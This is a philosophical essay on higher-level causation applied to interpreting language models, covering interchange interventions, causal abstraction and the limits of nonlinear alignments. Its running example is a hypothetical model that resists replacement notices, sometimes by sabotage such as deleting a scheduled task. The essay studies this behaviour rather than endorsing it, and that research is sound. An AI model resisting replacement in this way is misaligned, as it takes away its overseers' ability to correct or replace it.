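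Scientists in other fields also don't hold lower-level realizers fixed when they test a higher-level cause. Nobody would test the effect of total cholesterol while holding both HDL and LDL fixed, or test a pill while keeping its chemical composition identical to the placebo's. Researchers hold other causes fixed to rule out confounders, which could make two things vary together when neither affects the other. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, Woodward (2022) argues that a lower-level realizer is not a potential confounder, because an intervention on the higher-level state also changes the realizer to match.

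The amendment leaves in place a separate requirement that Woodward calls independent fixability in *Downward Causation and Levels*. Any value of a cause must be able to occur with any value of its effect. S and A fail this test, so neither can cause the other, but S and resistance pass it because a model could register a threat and comply, or resist without registering one.

Motives also pass this test. A desire to drink beer is distinct from drinking it, because people sometimes want a beer and don't drink one, or drink one out of politeness. This answers an older objection from some philosophers, that the desire can't cause the drinking because the two are logically connected. Similarly, a model could aim to avoid replacement and still comply. If researchers counted a model as having this aim only when it resisted, the aim and the resistance would no longer be distinct, and the aim could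 not explain the resistance.

The amendment needs care in a network, because many other states also supervene on the activations, such as the model's suspicion that it is in a test. Suppose researchers change the activations and this removes both the threat and the suspicion. If the amendment let them change any part of A, this would pass as an intervention on S, and any effect of the suspicion would count as an effect of the threat. To avoid this, researchers have to treat the suspicion as a separate variable and hold it fixed when they change the activations that carry the threat.

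### States that do nothing

Baumgartner accepts that the amended definition makes higher-level causes possible, but argues that it can't provide evidence for them. Suppose one hypothesis is that both S and A affect resistance, and another is that only A does and S is a mere by-product. Their predictions differ only about what would happen if someone changed S while holding A fixed, which nobody can do. Every possible experiment therefore fits both equally well. Yet the amended definition counts S as a cause whenever changing it together with its basis changes the rate of resistance.

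Baumgartner considers two ways to understand this verdict. If it is a claim about the world, it assumes that all higher-level states of this kind have effects, which an epiphenomenalist denies. If it is a convention for drawing causal diagrams, it is harmless but doesn't show that S is a cause, because someone could just as well adopt the convention of drawing as few arrows as possible, which would remove S's arrow.

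Baumgartner also rejects the comparison with cholesterol. Total cholesterol is the sum of its components, so it can't have an effect separate from theirs, and there is nothing to confound. But if a mental state had causal powers of its own, it is unclear why its physical basis could not confound a test of them.

According to Baumgartner, Woodward answers that the two hypotheses describe the same causal structure, because no possible manipulation would distinguish them. People who think causation involves more than manipulation will not find this convincing.

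But the rejoinder has much less force against the representation reading than against the philosophers Baumgartner had in mind, who held that mental states have causal powers beyond those of the brain states that realize them. A researcher who says that a model resisted because it registered a threat need not believe anything similar. "Registers a threat" may summarize the activations, much as total cholesterol summarizes its components. Baumgartner says that claims about the total and claims about the components describe the same mechanism in more or less detail, and the representation reading requires no more than this.

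The amended test can also detect states that are idle in a more ordinary sense. Suppose a probe can detect a threat from the activations, but the network doesn't use this information. Researchers alter the activations so that the probe no longer detects a threat, and the rate of resistance stays at 30%. The state that the probe detected is then not a cause, even under the amended definition. No experiment could detect a state that does nothing itself while its basis affects behavior, but it is hard to see what a developer would do differently after learning that a model had one.

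### When the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one

List and Menzies reverse the exclusion argument, holding that a higher-level cause can exclude a lower-level one. In one of their examples, researchers in Richard Andersen's laboratory at Caltech recorded neurons in a brain region that encodes monkeys' plans to reach. From the average firing rates, a program predicted with 67.5% accuracy which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Many different sequences of firing produce the same average rates, so many exact neural patterns can realize the same intention. The usual exclusion argument implies that the exact pattern caused the reach and the intention did not.

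List and Menzies disagree, because they think of a cause as something that makes a difference. On their definition, F makes a difference to G if G occurs in every relevantly similar situation with F and in none without F. The monkey's intention meets both conditions, but the exact neural pattern does not meet the second. Without that pattern, the monkey would probably have had a slightly different one that realized the same intention, and it would have reached for the target anyway.

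The same reasoning applies to two patterns of activations that both register a threat. Suppose an English notice produces pattern 1 and a French notice produces pattern 2, and a run with pattern 1 ended in resistance. List and Menzies set chance aside, so suppose also that any given state always leads to the same behavior.

| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | No threat registered | What makes the difference |
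|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Resists | Resists | Complies | Registering a threat |
| Model B | Resists | Complies | Complies | Pattern 1 |

In model A, pattern 1 does not make the difference, because the model would also have resisted with pattern 2. The higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, which happens when the effect is insensitive to how the higher-level state is realized. In model B, registering a threat does not always lead to resistance, so it does not make the difference, and the lower-level cause excludes the higher-level one, as Kim would expect.

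Pattern 1 and registering a threat can also both be causes. If the company would never send a notice in French, runs with pattern 2 may not be relevantly similar to the actual run. If they aren't, every relevantly similar run that registers a threat has pattern 1, so both make the difference in model B. List and Menzies conclude that the exclusion principle is true of some systems and false of others, and that only empirical research can show which.

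Kim would not accept this as a refutation, since he thought that causing an effect means producing it, which is a stronger relation than making a difference to it. List and Menzies reply that nobody has made the notion of production clear. If it means that the cause guarantees the effect under a wide range of conditions, then a man who takes birth control pills has a cause that produces his failure to become pregnant, even though he would not have become pregnant without them.

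Their result treats proportionality as a condition on causes, which is a weakness because it then faces the same problem about Socrates and the hemlock. Woodward agrees that insensitivity to lower-level detail matters but denies that a higher-level cause excludes a lower-level one. In model A, replacing pattern 1 with a pattern that registers no threat would have prevented the resistance, so pattern 1 is also a cause by Woodward's minimal standard.

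The result is also of limited use for a network, because it gives no reason to prefer one higher-level description to another. Adding a comma to the notice would change many activations slightly, and usually the model would behave the same way. An exact pattern of activations will therefore almost never make the difference to the model's behavior, whichever higher-level description is right. The serious rivals to "registers a threat" are other summaries of the same activations, such as "registers a dramatic turn in the story" or "suspects a test".

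### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward's own account asks only whether a higher-level description leaves out anything that matters to the effect. Lower-level detail is conditionally irrelevant if it makes no further difference to the effect once the higher-level variable is fixed. For S, A and resistance, this requires three things:

- Some intervention on S changes the probability of resistance.
- Some intervention on A changes the probability of resistance.
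- P(R = 1 | do(A = a)) = P(R = 1 | do(A = a′)) for any two patterns a and a′ with S(a) = S(a′).

Here S(a) is 1 if pattern a registers a threat and 0 if it doesn't. The last condition means that patterns with the same value of S lead to the same rate of resistance. Woodward states the idea mainly for deterministic systems, but it extends naturally to probabilistic ones.

The condition is much stronger than the claim that different patterns can realize the same state. In model B, two patterns register a threat, but only one leads to resistance, so the activations still affect whether the model resists once S is fixed.

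The pressure of a gas comes close to meeting the condition. The gas's temperature and volume can replace a full description of its molecules, which would take more than 10²⁴ numbers, six for each molecule's position and momentum. Chemists can likewise ignore most of what happens inside an atomic nucleus once they know its mass and charge. Woodward quotes the physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, who observe that if large-scale behavior weren't insensitive to such details, we would have to model a bulldozer's quarks to model the bulldozer.

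Robertson (2021) uses the same idea in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?* to explain why ecologists can study migrating wildebeest without quantum mechanics. The physics matters, because the migration could not have been different unless the physics had been different too. But once the ecological facts are given, most of the physical detail makes no further difference. Robertson stresses that this independence comes in degrees, since some lower-level details may still matter when others don't.

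Conditional irrelevance also depends on the effect being explained. The temperature and pressure of a gas are not enough to explain its specific heat, which requires quantum mechanics. Similarly, S might be enough to explain whether a model resists but not how it words its refusal.

If the condition holds, the activations are still causes, but someone who knows that the model registered a threat would learn nothing more about the chance of resistance from the exact activations. The explanation in terms of S is then as good as the one in terms of A, even for someone who could give both explanations. Woodward doesn't claim that the explanation in terms of S is better, and researchers don't need it to be.

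### Measuring conditional irrelevance in a network

To test the condition, researchers first need a way to identify patterns that register a threat without looking at whether the model resists. If they call every pattern that leads to resistance a threat pattern, the condition will hold almost by definition. They then collect patterns from notices that differ in language, length and tone. In otherwise identical runs, they replace the activations that the original notice produced with each pattern, and they repeat this many times to measure how often the model resists.

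Suppose researchers test 20 activation patterns that register a threat, with 200 runs each, and the average rate of resistance is 30%. Even if every pattern has the same true rate, the measured rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points. Conditional irrelevance therefore predicts a measured standard deviation near 3.2 points. If the measured value is 8 points, the true rates vary with a standard deviation of about √(8² − 3.2²) = 7.3 points, and conditional irrelevance fails.

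The condition may still hold approximately. Suppose the researchers also test 20 patterns that register no threat, and that these all have a true rate of 2%. Whether a pattern registers a threat then accounts for about 88% of the variance in the true rates across all 40 patterns. Woodward accepts such approximations. He also requires the condition to hold only for almost all lower-level states, or only for those likely to occur. This is useful for networks because researchers can insert activations that no ordinary prompt would produce, and strange behavior in response to these would matter little.

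Rare exceptions can matter more for safety, however, than they do for a gas. If one threat pattern in a thousand leads to resistance in 95% of runs, it barely affects the average, but an attacker could look for prompts that produce that pattern.

Researchers can run a similar test on the prompt, without access to the activations, by checking whether differently worded notices that make the same threat lead to the same rate of resistance. The rates will probably often differ, because two statements of legality had different effects in the funding email scenario, and there is little reason to expect models to be less sensitive to the wording of threats.

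When the condition fails, researchers can make the higher-level variable more detailed, for example by recording how severe a threat the model registers or how much certainty it assigns to the replacement. The added detail can explain some of the remaining variation, but too much makes the test worthless, because a variable with a separate value for every pattern of activations would meet the condition trivially. Woodward therefore requires the higher-level variables to have far fewer dimensions than the lower-level ones.

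An explanation can also combine levels. Woodward thinks facts about neurons probably matter to much of human behavior even when the psychological facts are fixed, and that in those cases an explanation that includes both is better than a purely psychological one. An explanation of a model's resistance might likewise combine "registers a threat" with some feature of the activations that has no everyday name.

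### Whether the hardware would exclude the activations

If Kim's exclusion argument shows that registering a threat causes nothing, it may show the same about activations, which are themselves realized in a computer's physical states. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, asks whether the argument would leave causal power only at the bottom level of physics.

An activation is a number, such as 0.75. A computer's memory stores this number as a pattern of electric charge. Different kinds of chip can store the same number in physically different ways, so the activation is not identical to any one pattern of charge. It supervenes on the physical state of the chip, which is sufficient for what the chip does next. All the argument's premises therefore hold for activations too, and they imply that activations cause nothing.

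The hardware accounts for the output even more completely than the computation does. If a stray particle flips a bit in the chip's memory, the output may change, although nothing in the weights or the earlier activations explains why. The computation is sufficient for the output only while the hardware works properly. So someone who denies that threats are causes because the activations are sufficient for the output should also deny that activations are causes, because the hardware is sufficient too.

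If we accept this and say that only fundamental physics contains real causes, then smoking doesn't cause cancer either, and claims about what models register are no worse off than claims in medicine. On this view, if physics has no bottom level, there would be no causes at all.

Defenders of the argument have two main replies. Kim himself gave one, which is that the argument applies only to different properties of the same thing and not to a whole and its parts. A table can break a floor with its weight, although none of its molecules could. This reply may stop causal power from draining from the chip to its electrons. It doesn't obviously stop causal power from draining from the activations to the chip, because an activation and a pattern of charge are both states of the same memory cells. The charge counts as 0.75 only because of how the circuits use it, much as many philosophers think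 a brain state counts as a pain because of the role it plays.

The better reply is that activations are not really distinct from the hardware. Engineers have specified which physical states stand for which numbers, so anyone who knows the state of the chip can work out every activation. Activations are then related to the charges on the chip as total cholesterol is to its components, and the two don't compete as causes. Nobody has a comparable rule for "registers a threat". Until somebody finds one, a defender can say that the argument applies to registering a threat but not to the activations.

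This reply does distinguish the two cases, but the advantage it gives the activations may not last. If S supervenes on A, each pattern of activations determines whether the model registers a threat. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so there are finitely many patterns, and in principle somebody could list the ones in which the model registers a threat. The defender may object that an enormous list is not a real reduction, whereas the engineers' rule fits on a page. The disagreement is then about how simple the rule is. If researchers found a short rule that picks out those patterns, registering a threat would be as safe from exclusion as the activations are.

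## Testing a higher-level cause inside the network

Even if a state such as registering a threat can be a cause, researchers have to find out whether it is one in a particular model. Editing the prompt shows how the rate of resistance depends on the text, but not what happens between the text and the behavior. Some philosophers think a causal claim explains very little until someone describes those intermediate steps.

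### The demand for a mechanism

These philosophers, known as mechanists, hold that we explain what a system does by describing its parts and how they work together. A randomized trial, for example, can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how the drug works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carl Craver regards even the Hodgkin-Huxley model of how a nerve cell fires as a "mechanism sketch". The model gave a role to channels in the cell's membrane but did not specify the molecular mechanism that opens and closes them. By this standard, a scenario experiment doesn't provide even a sketch. It might show that a replacement notice raises the rate of resistance from 10% to 30%, but it doesn't examine what happens inside the network.

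Woodward and the philosopher Michael Rescorla object that this would rule out many good explanations. Rescorla defends Bayesian models of perception, which treat seeing as an estimate based on the light that reaches the eye and on what earlier experience has made likely. These models can answer what-if questions, such as what somebody would have seen in different light, without mentioning neurons. Rescorla compares them to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. Describing the molecules adds to the law's explanatory power, but Rescorla thinks the law explains something without them. Woodward makes a similar point about models of how people retrieve a whole memory from a partial cue. These models leave out most neural detail, but Woodward thinks they still explain retrieval if they correctly capture what depends on what in the brain.

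Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, reply that mechanists can accept all of this. They distinguish explaining an event by its causes from explaining a regularity by the parts that produce it. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer and it pops. The gas law helps explain why it popped, because it indicates what would have happened at a lower temperature. But the law doesn't explain why gases expand when heated. It only restates that fact more precisely, and a real explanation has to mention the molecules. Citing the law would be like saying that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep.

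This narrows the mechanist objection. The replacement notice can explain why the model resisted more often in one set of runs than in another, but not why the model responds to such notices by resisting. Citing a "tendency to resist threats" would be another dormitive virtue, because it only renames the behavior. The text reading is only about the difference between runs, so it needs no account of what happens inside the network. The representation reading does need one, because it is a claim about a step between the text and the behavior.

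The philosopher Michael Strevens connects the two kinds of explanation more closely. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Depth*, he holds that the same causal mechanism explains a generalization and each of its instances. A full explanation of the balloon's popping would then have to include the molecules, just as a full explanation of the gas law does. But Strevens lets scientists treat part of a system as a black box. They assume that a mechanism produces its behavior, without describing that mechanism, and explain the rest. Such an explanation is acceptable, although somebody should in principle be able to deepen it by describing the missing mechanism.

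Strevens also restricts which processes can be grouped together as one cause. A rock and a sonic boom can both shatter a window, but he doesn't allow "a rock or a sonic boom" as a single cause in an explanation that stands on its own, because the two processes are too different physically. Critics think this is too strict. Ecologists use the same equations for lions hunting zebras and spiders catching flies, and don't seem to regard the resulting explanations as shallow.

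Strevens's worry has a practical version for language models, although similarity in fundamental physics hardly matters for them. Suppose English replacement notices raise resistance because the model registers a threat, while French ones raise it because the model misreads an instruction. "Replacement notices cause resistance" would be true in both languages, but correcting the misreading would fix only the French case. A developer can reduce resistance immediately by no longer sending notices, which doesn't require looking inside the network. But there is good reason to look inside if the developer wants to know whether a fix will work for new notices.

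### Opening the box

A researcher with a model's weights can record every activation and change any of them, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. This access doesn't produce understanding by itself. Geiger, Potts and Icard (2023), in *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation*, point out that a complete causal explanation of a network's output is easy to give in terms of neurons and weights, but nobody can follow it. An explanation in terms of familiar concepts is also easy to give, but it may not be true of the network, and the difficulty is to find out when it is.

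Siegel and Craver describe three findings about the brain that can be true without revealing how people retrieve memories. Experiments on networks have close counterparts:

| Finding about the brain | Why it may mislead | Counterpart in a network |
|---|---|---|
| A region becomes active when people recall something | The region may only respond to the recall | A probe finds information about a threat |
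| Removing a region prevents recall | Swelling may have damaged a neighboring region | Switching off some neurons prevents resistance |
| Stimulating a region produces a memory | The stimulation may have spread | Adding a pattern to the activations produces resistance |

Changing a network's activations tests more than a probe does, but a large or crude change can put the network into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner therefore ask for changes in behavior that fit the hypothesis and that disturbing the network alone couldn't explain. A test is most useful if the hypothesis predicts a particular result that its rivals do not.

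### Copying activations between runs

Causal abstraction is a formal relation in which interventions on a simple high-level model match interventions on a detailed low-level one. The low-level model is the network, and the high-level model is a hypothesis about what the network computes, written as a few variables with rules connecting them.

The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the idea with a network that correctly adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, then adds the third. For the inputs 1, 3 and 5, the intermediate sum is 4 and the output is 9. For 4, 5 and 6, the intermediate sum is 9 and the output is 15. Replacing the 4 in the first calculation with the 9 from the second would change the output to 9 + 5 = 14.

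Researchers can make the same replacement in the network. They pick the neurons that they think hold the intermediate sum and record their activations while the network adds 4, 5 and 6. Then they run the network on 1, 3 and 5 and insert the recorded activations into the same neurons. If the output is 14, they have some evidence that these neurons hold the intermediate sum. The number 14 is not the answer to either problem, so the network is unlikely to produce it for some other reason.

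This procedure is called an interchange intervention. Researchers repeat it with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network gives the predicted output. A network can get every addition right and still score badly, because it may combine the numbers in some other way.

In symbols, the high-level model H is an abstraction of the low-level model L if

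τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i in the chosen set. Here Lᵢ is the network after the intervention, ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the high-level model, and τ translates the state of the network into values of the high-level variables. It makes no difference whether we intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and apply it to the high-level model.

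### A toy model of resistance

Suppose a model resists only when a notice threatens to replace it and its instructions are unclear about whether it must accept replacement. For simplicity, suppose also that its behavior is deterministic. The hypothesis has two intermediate variables, S and U. S is 1 if the model registers a threat, and U is 1 if it registers that the instructions are unclear. The model resists if both are 1.

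| Prompt | S | U | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice, clear instructions | 0 | 0 | Complies |
| No notice, unclear instructions | 0 | 1 | Complies |
| Notice, clear instructions | 1 | 0 | Complies |
| Notice, unclear instructions | 1 | 1 | Resists |

Researchers can then test the hypothesis in four steps:

1. They choose the high-level model, which here is the rule that the model resists if S and U are both 1.
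2. They align its variables with parts of the network, for example by proposing that one group of neurons carries S and another carries U.
3. They run the network on a prompt with a notice and clear instructions, record the activations aligned with S, and copy them into a run with no notice and unclear instructions.
4. They compare the behavior with the prediction. The altered run should have S = 1 from the first prompt and U = 1 from the second, so the model should resist.

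The model complies with both prompts when no activations are copied. If it resists after the copying, the activations can't simply have carried a decision to resist, because the run they came from contained no such decision.

Another network could behave exactly as in the table without registering a threat separately, so behavior on these four prompts alone could not distinguish the two networks. This second network would go straight from the prompt to a single variable D, which is 1 if the model will resist. If researchers mistook the neurons that carry D for those that carry S, they would copy D = 0 from one run into the other, and the model would go on complying.

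Woodward's *Mechanistic Explanation* gives a central place to modularity, roughly the ability to change one part of a system without changing how the others work. The first network is modular in this respect because S and U can change independently. Nothing in the second network corresponds to a change in S alone.

The toy model also shows how to interpret an accuracy score. Any of the four prompts can supply the activations and any can receive them, which gives 16 pairs. All 16 results match the prediction in the first network, and 12 (75%) match in the second. Copying activations that have no effect on the output would also score 75%, because the hypothesis predicts no change in behavior for 12 of the pairs, so a score of 75% doesn't support the hypothesis here. Researchers should report the score that a useless alignment would get, and look separately at the pairs for which the rival hypotheses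 disagree.

With a real language model, the prediction is a rate. In the earlier invented example, a threat raised resistance from 10% to 30% under ambiguous instructions and left it at 1% under clear ones. If researchers copy S from a run with a threat and clear instructions into a run with no threat and ambiguous instructions, resistance should rise to about 30%. If they have actually copied a decision, resistance should fall to about 1%.

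Copying in the other direction is harder. If the notice is still in the prompt, the model can use it again each time it produces a word, so a threat removed from one place may reappear in another. Researchers may have to repeat the replacement throughout the run. Otherwise, a small effect could mean either that S hardly matters or that the network restored it.

### When a network implements a computation

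In the toy model, separate groups of neurons carry S and U. Trained networks rarely separate variables this way. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, therefore allow a translation step before the matching, which describes the network's state in new variables without losing information. A network implements a computation if, after a suitable translation, the computation is a simplified version of the network that gets the effects of interventions right.

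A two-neuron example shows why it helps to translate activations into variables before intervening. Suppose the first neuron's activation is S + U and the second's is S − U. In the source run, S = 1 and U = 0, so the activations are 1 and 1. In the receiving run, S = 0 and U = 1, so they are 1 and −1. The researchers want to change S to 1 in the receiving run and leave U at 1, which requires activations of 2 and 0. Copying the first neuron's activation from the source run changes nothing, because it is 1 in both runs. Copying the second changes both variables, giving S = 1 and U = 0. Instead, the researchers can compute S as half the sum of the two activations and U as half their difference, replace S alone, and convert the result back into activations.

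This translation is linear, meaning it only adds fixed multiples of the activations. In one experiment that Geiger and colleagues describe, a network was given two pairs of objects. The objects in each pair were either the same or different, and the network had to determine whether both pairs had the same relation. The researchers wanted to know whether it classified each pair separately and then compared the results. They found no match between the variables of this procedure and separate groups of neurons, but they did find a match after a linear translation of the activations.

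Other translations are stranger because they supply variables that the circuit never stores. Suppose a circuit stores whether the first pair matches and also stores the final answer, which it computes directly from all four objects. Together, these two facts determine whether the second pair matches, so a translation can supply that as a variable. To intervene on it, an experimenter may have to replace the rules by which the circuit computes, not just a stored value. If the definition allows any translation, this circuit implements the same procedure, though many people would deny that it does.

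### What makes an internal state a representation

Geiger and colleagues also use causal abstraction to say when part of a network represents something. They adopt three criteria from earlier work by Harding. The part must carry information about the thing, the network must use that information for its task, and the part must be capable of misrepresenting the thing. If the claim is that a network represents a threat, a probe can provide evidence that the activations carry information about the threat, and a successful interchange intervention can provide evidence that the network uses that information.

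Misrepresentation is harder to establish. Suppose a state that normally appears when the model reads a threat to itself also appears when it reads that the payroll software will be replaced, and the model resists in both cases. We could say that the model has mistaken the payroll notice for a threat to itself, or that the state correctly registers any announced replacement. The second description fits both responses, while the first treats the payroll response as an error.

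Geiger and colleagues face the same choice with a network that almost implements a procedure. One could always describe a more complicated procedure that includes the network's mistakes, but then nothing would count as a mistake. They suggest that the simpler, less accurate description may be preferable because it predicts better in general, or because the larger system treats the odd response as an error and tends to correct it.

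This makes the philosophical question about the payroll notice partly testable. If the model corrects itself when it rereads the notice and identifies that it concerns other software, "mistook it for a threat" is a reasonable description. If the model resists just as often after correctly identifying this, "registers any announced replacement" fits better, and the label from representation reading is wrong.

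### An alignment for any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a serious difficulty for the whole approach. They prove that, without restrictions on the translation, researchers can match any network to any algorithm for the same task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Each layer of the network preserves all the information in the input.
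- In each layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If a layer preserves the whole prompt, some function of its activations will indicate whether the prompt contains a notice, even if the network never uses this fact. And if some state of the layer leads to resistance, the translation can assign that state to "threat registered, instructions unclear". An interchange intervention will then succeed because of how the researchers constructed the translation, whatever the network was computing.

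This affects the disputes that matter most for the representation reading. The hypotheses "registers a threat", "registers a dramatic turn in the story" and "suspects a test" may all predict the same behavior on an experiment's prompts. If all the assumptions hold and any translation is allowed, each can score perfectly.

The experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained translations ranging from a simple one that used individual neurons to flexible nonlinear ones that are themselves neural networks. They first used the task with two pairs of objects. In a trained network, accuracy for the expected procedure dropped in the third layer with a linear translation but was nearly perfect in every layer with a nonlinear one. The most complex translation also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing.

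They then turned to Pythia, a family of small language models. The models had to complete sentences in which two people find something and one gives it to the other, so the right answer is the recipient's name. The hypothesis was that the model registers the order of the names and uses it to choose. With a nonlinear translation, models of every size matched this procedure perfectly before any training. The largest started to succeed at the task only after about 3,000 training steps, so a perfect match can't show that a model is working out who received the object.

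Every translation that Sutter and colleagues tried failed for one algorithm, in which a network solving the first task copies the first object into an intermediate variable. Accuracy stayed near 50%, about what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question. They attribute this to the limited power of their translations, since the information seemed to be present in the network. Their theorem guarantees that a suitable translation exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that it will work on new inputs.

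### Restricting the translation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition. They argue that, from a purely interventionist point of view, even a strange translation gives researchers what they need, because they can use it to work out how to change the network to get each predicted result. They conclude that implementing an algorithm is a minimal condition, and that a true claim of implementation may explain very little. A good explanation should also help us predict what the system will do with new inputs or after more training.

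They add that Sutter and colleagues found the required translations strikingly difficult to learn. This is true of the algorithm that stayed near 50%, but not of the others, for which the translations worked even on untrained networks. Difficulty of learning is therefore little protection against spurious translations, and requiring a translation to predict new cases is a better safeguard. If researchers fit a translation to English emails about replacement, they can test it without further adjustment on French emails, calendar entries and lines of a configuration file. A translation that only relies on accidental features of the first emails should fail on the others.

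Some evidence suggests that this works. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments by Huang and others, who applied linear translations to find the variables a language model used to check whether a price lay between two numbers. Locating these variables helped predict whether the model would succeed on variants of the task, such as prices in Turkish lira, where other methods of prediction could fail.

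Another proposal is to allow only linear translations. A later layer can easily read information that an earlier one stores linearly, so the network is more likely to use it. The results for Pythia fit this, since linear translations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy followed the model's success at the task. Under this restriction, the score seems to reflect something the model has learned.

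But networks don't have to store everything linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly nonlinear way, though they know of no pretrained large language model that has been shown to store a causal variable nonlinearly. If such variables exist, a linear search will miss them. So a successful linear translation is stronger evidence that a model registers threats than a failed one is that it doesn't.

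Some philosophers would instead allow only translations that use natural properties, or would decide what a state represents on independent grounds before asking what the network computes. But natural properties are no easier to identify here than they were for proportionality, and an independent theory of representation would need its own defense. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers had the same argument about probes, because a powerful enough probe can memorize the answers it is supposed to find. Those researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be.

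Researchers can report how accuracy changes as they allow more complex translations, and repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network. If a simple translation scores 95% on the trained model and 50% on the untrained one, the trained weights account for the difference. If a complex translation scores 95% on both, researchers have learned nothing about the trained model. An untrained copy is an imperfect control for a threat scenario because it can't resist in any recognizable way. Researchers could still measure how well the alignment predicts the probabilities the copy assigns to particular words.

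### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers who study the inside of networks often claim more than their methods can support. They use Judea Pearl's distinction between three kinds of question. One can ask whether two things go together, whether changing one changes the other, or whether changing one would have changed the other in a particular case. Their main example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests:

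| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from the activations in one layer | Someone can decode refusal from that layer | The model represents or computes refusal there |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the change will work against new attacks |
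| A specific change would have produced a refusal in a run that went wrong | The change would have worked in that run | The change would work for other prompts |

Suppose researchers find a pattern of activation that predicts whether the prompt contains a threat, add it to the activations in other runs, and see more resistance. They have shown that adding the pattern increases resistance, but not that the pattern means "I am threatened" or that it normally contributes to the model's resistance. Joshi and colleagues warn that even a successful intervention doesn't settle what a feature of the network means.

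Several hypotheses often fit all the evidence. Joshi and colleagues consider a method that learns about a network's variables from pairs of texts. If sentiment and topic always change together in these pairs, the method can't recover either one separately. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. Looking at or weighing the filings won't reveal the difference, but bringing a magnet near them will.

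Threat scenarios have the same problem if every notice is both threatening and dramatic. Researchers may then find a variable that combines the two, and copying it between runs will change both, so the manipulation is ambiguous inside the network too. Better prompts might remove this ambiguity, but better mathematics won't. The researchers need dramatic notices that threaten nobody and dull ones that threaten the model.

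Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked how often mechanistic interpretability papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on these assumptions. The papers commonly cited a good test score, such as one measuring the effect of switching off part of a network, as evidence for a causal claim without saying what would have to be true for the score to support it. Two people then coded a sample of 30 papers and found the same general pattern, although some exact counts depended on the coding rules. The original ten were a small, deliberately chosen sample, so they don't provide a reliable estimate for the whole field.

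Lin and Liu recommend that researchers state their assumptions, check at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. For an interchange intervention on a threat, an obvious assumption to check is that the translation separates the threat from the suspicion of a test. If it doesn't, the result shows only that at least one of the two affects resistance.

### Applying the test to a replacement threat

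Researchers could test the representation reading with the lottery design, in which the company draws lots to decide whether to retire the model or its colleague. They would fit a linear translation to some of these prompts and set the others aside. They would then copy the variable for "I am being replaced" between runs and measure how often the model resists.

Suppose the model resists in 30% of runs when it is chosen and in 10% when its colleague is chosen. If copying the variable from the first kind of run into the second raises resistance to 30%, the variable is enough to produce the text's whole effect. If resistance rises only to 20%, perhaps half of the effect goes through something else, such as a general wariness that the translation didn't capture. If it stays at 10%, either the model doesn't use this variable or the researchers haven't found it.

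A few additional runs would make the result more convincing. Copying the corresponding activations between two runs in which the colleague is chosen should change nothing. A random change of the same size should also have no effect, if the original effect is not due to disturbance alone. As before, researchers would have to hold any suspicion of a test fixed. The same translation should also work on the notices they set aside, ideally in another language or format.

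Success would support the representation reading but leave the motive reading open, since an AI that only plays the role of a threatened machine would also respond to the copying. Testing for a motive requires a high-level model with more structure. If the AI aims to avoid replacement, its actions should depend on what it expects to prevent replacement.

Researchers could test whether a model aims to avoid being replaced by using two prompts in which it will be replaced. In the first, emailing a manager would prevent the replacement, and in the second, deleting a scheduled task would. The researchers would find the variable that carries the model's expectation about which action would work, then copy its value from the first prompt into the second. If the model has this aim, it should become more likely to email the manager and less likely to delete the task. If it is repeating a familiar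 pattern of sabotage, it should still delete the task.

The researchers must make sure that the copied variable doesn't simply carry a plan to send an email. They could check this as in the toy model, by copying the variable from a run in which the model has the same expectation but complies because its instructions are clear. A model that is playing a resourceful machine might also switch to the email. Its choices would then be sensitive to what prevents replacement, at least within the story, so the researchers would have to repeat the test with prompts that don't give it such a role.
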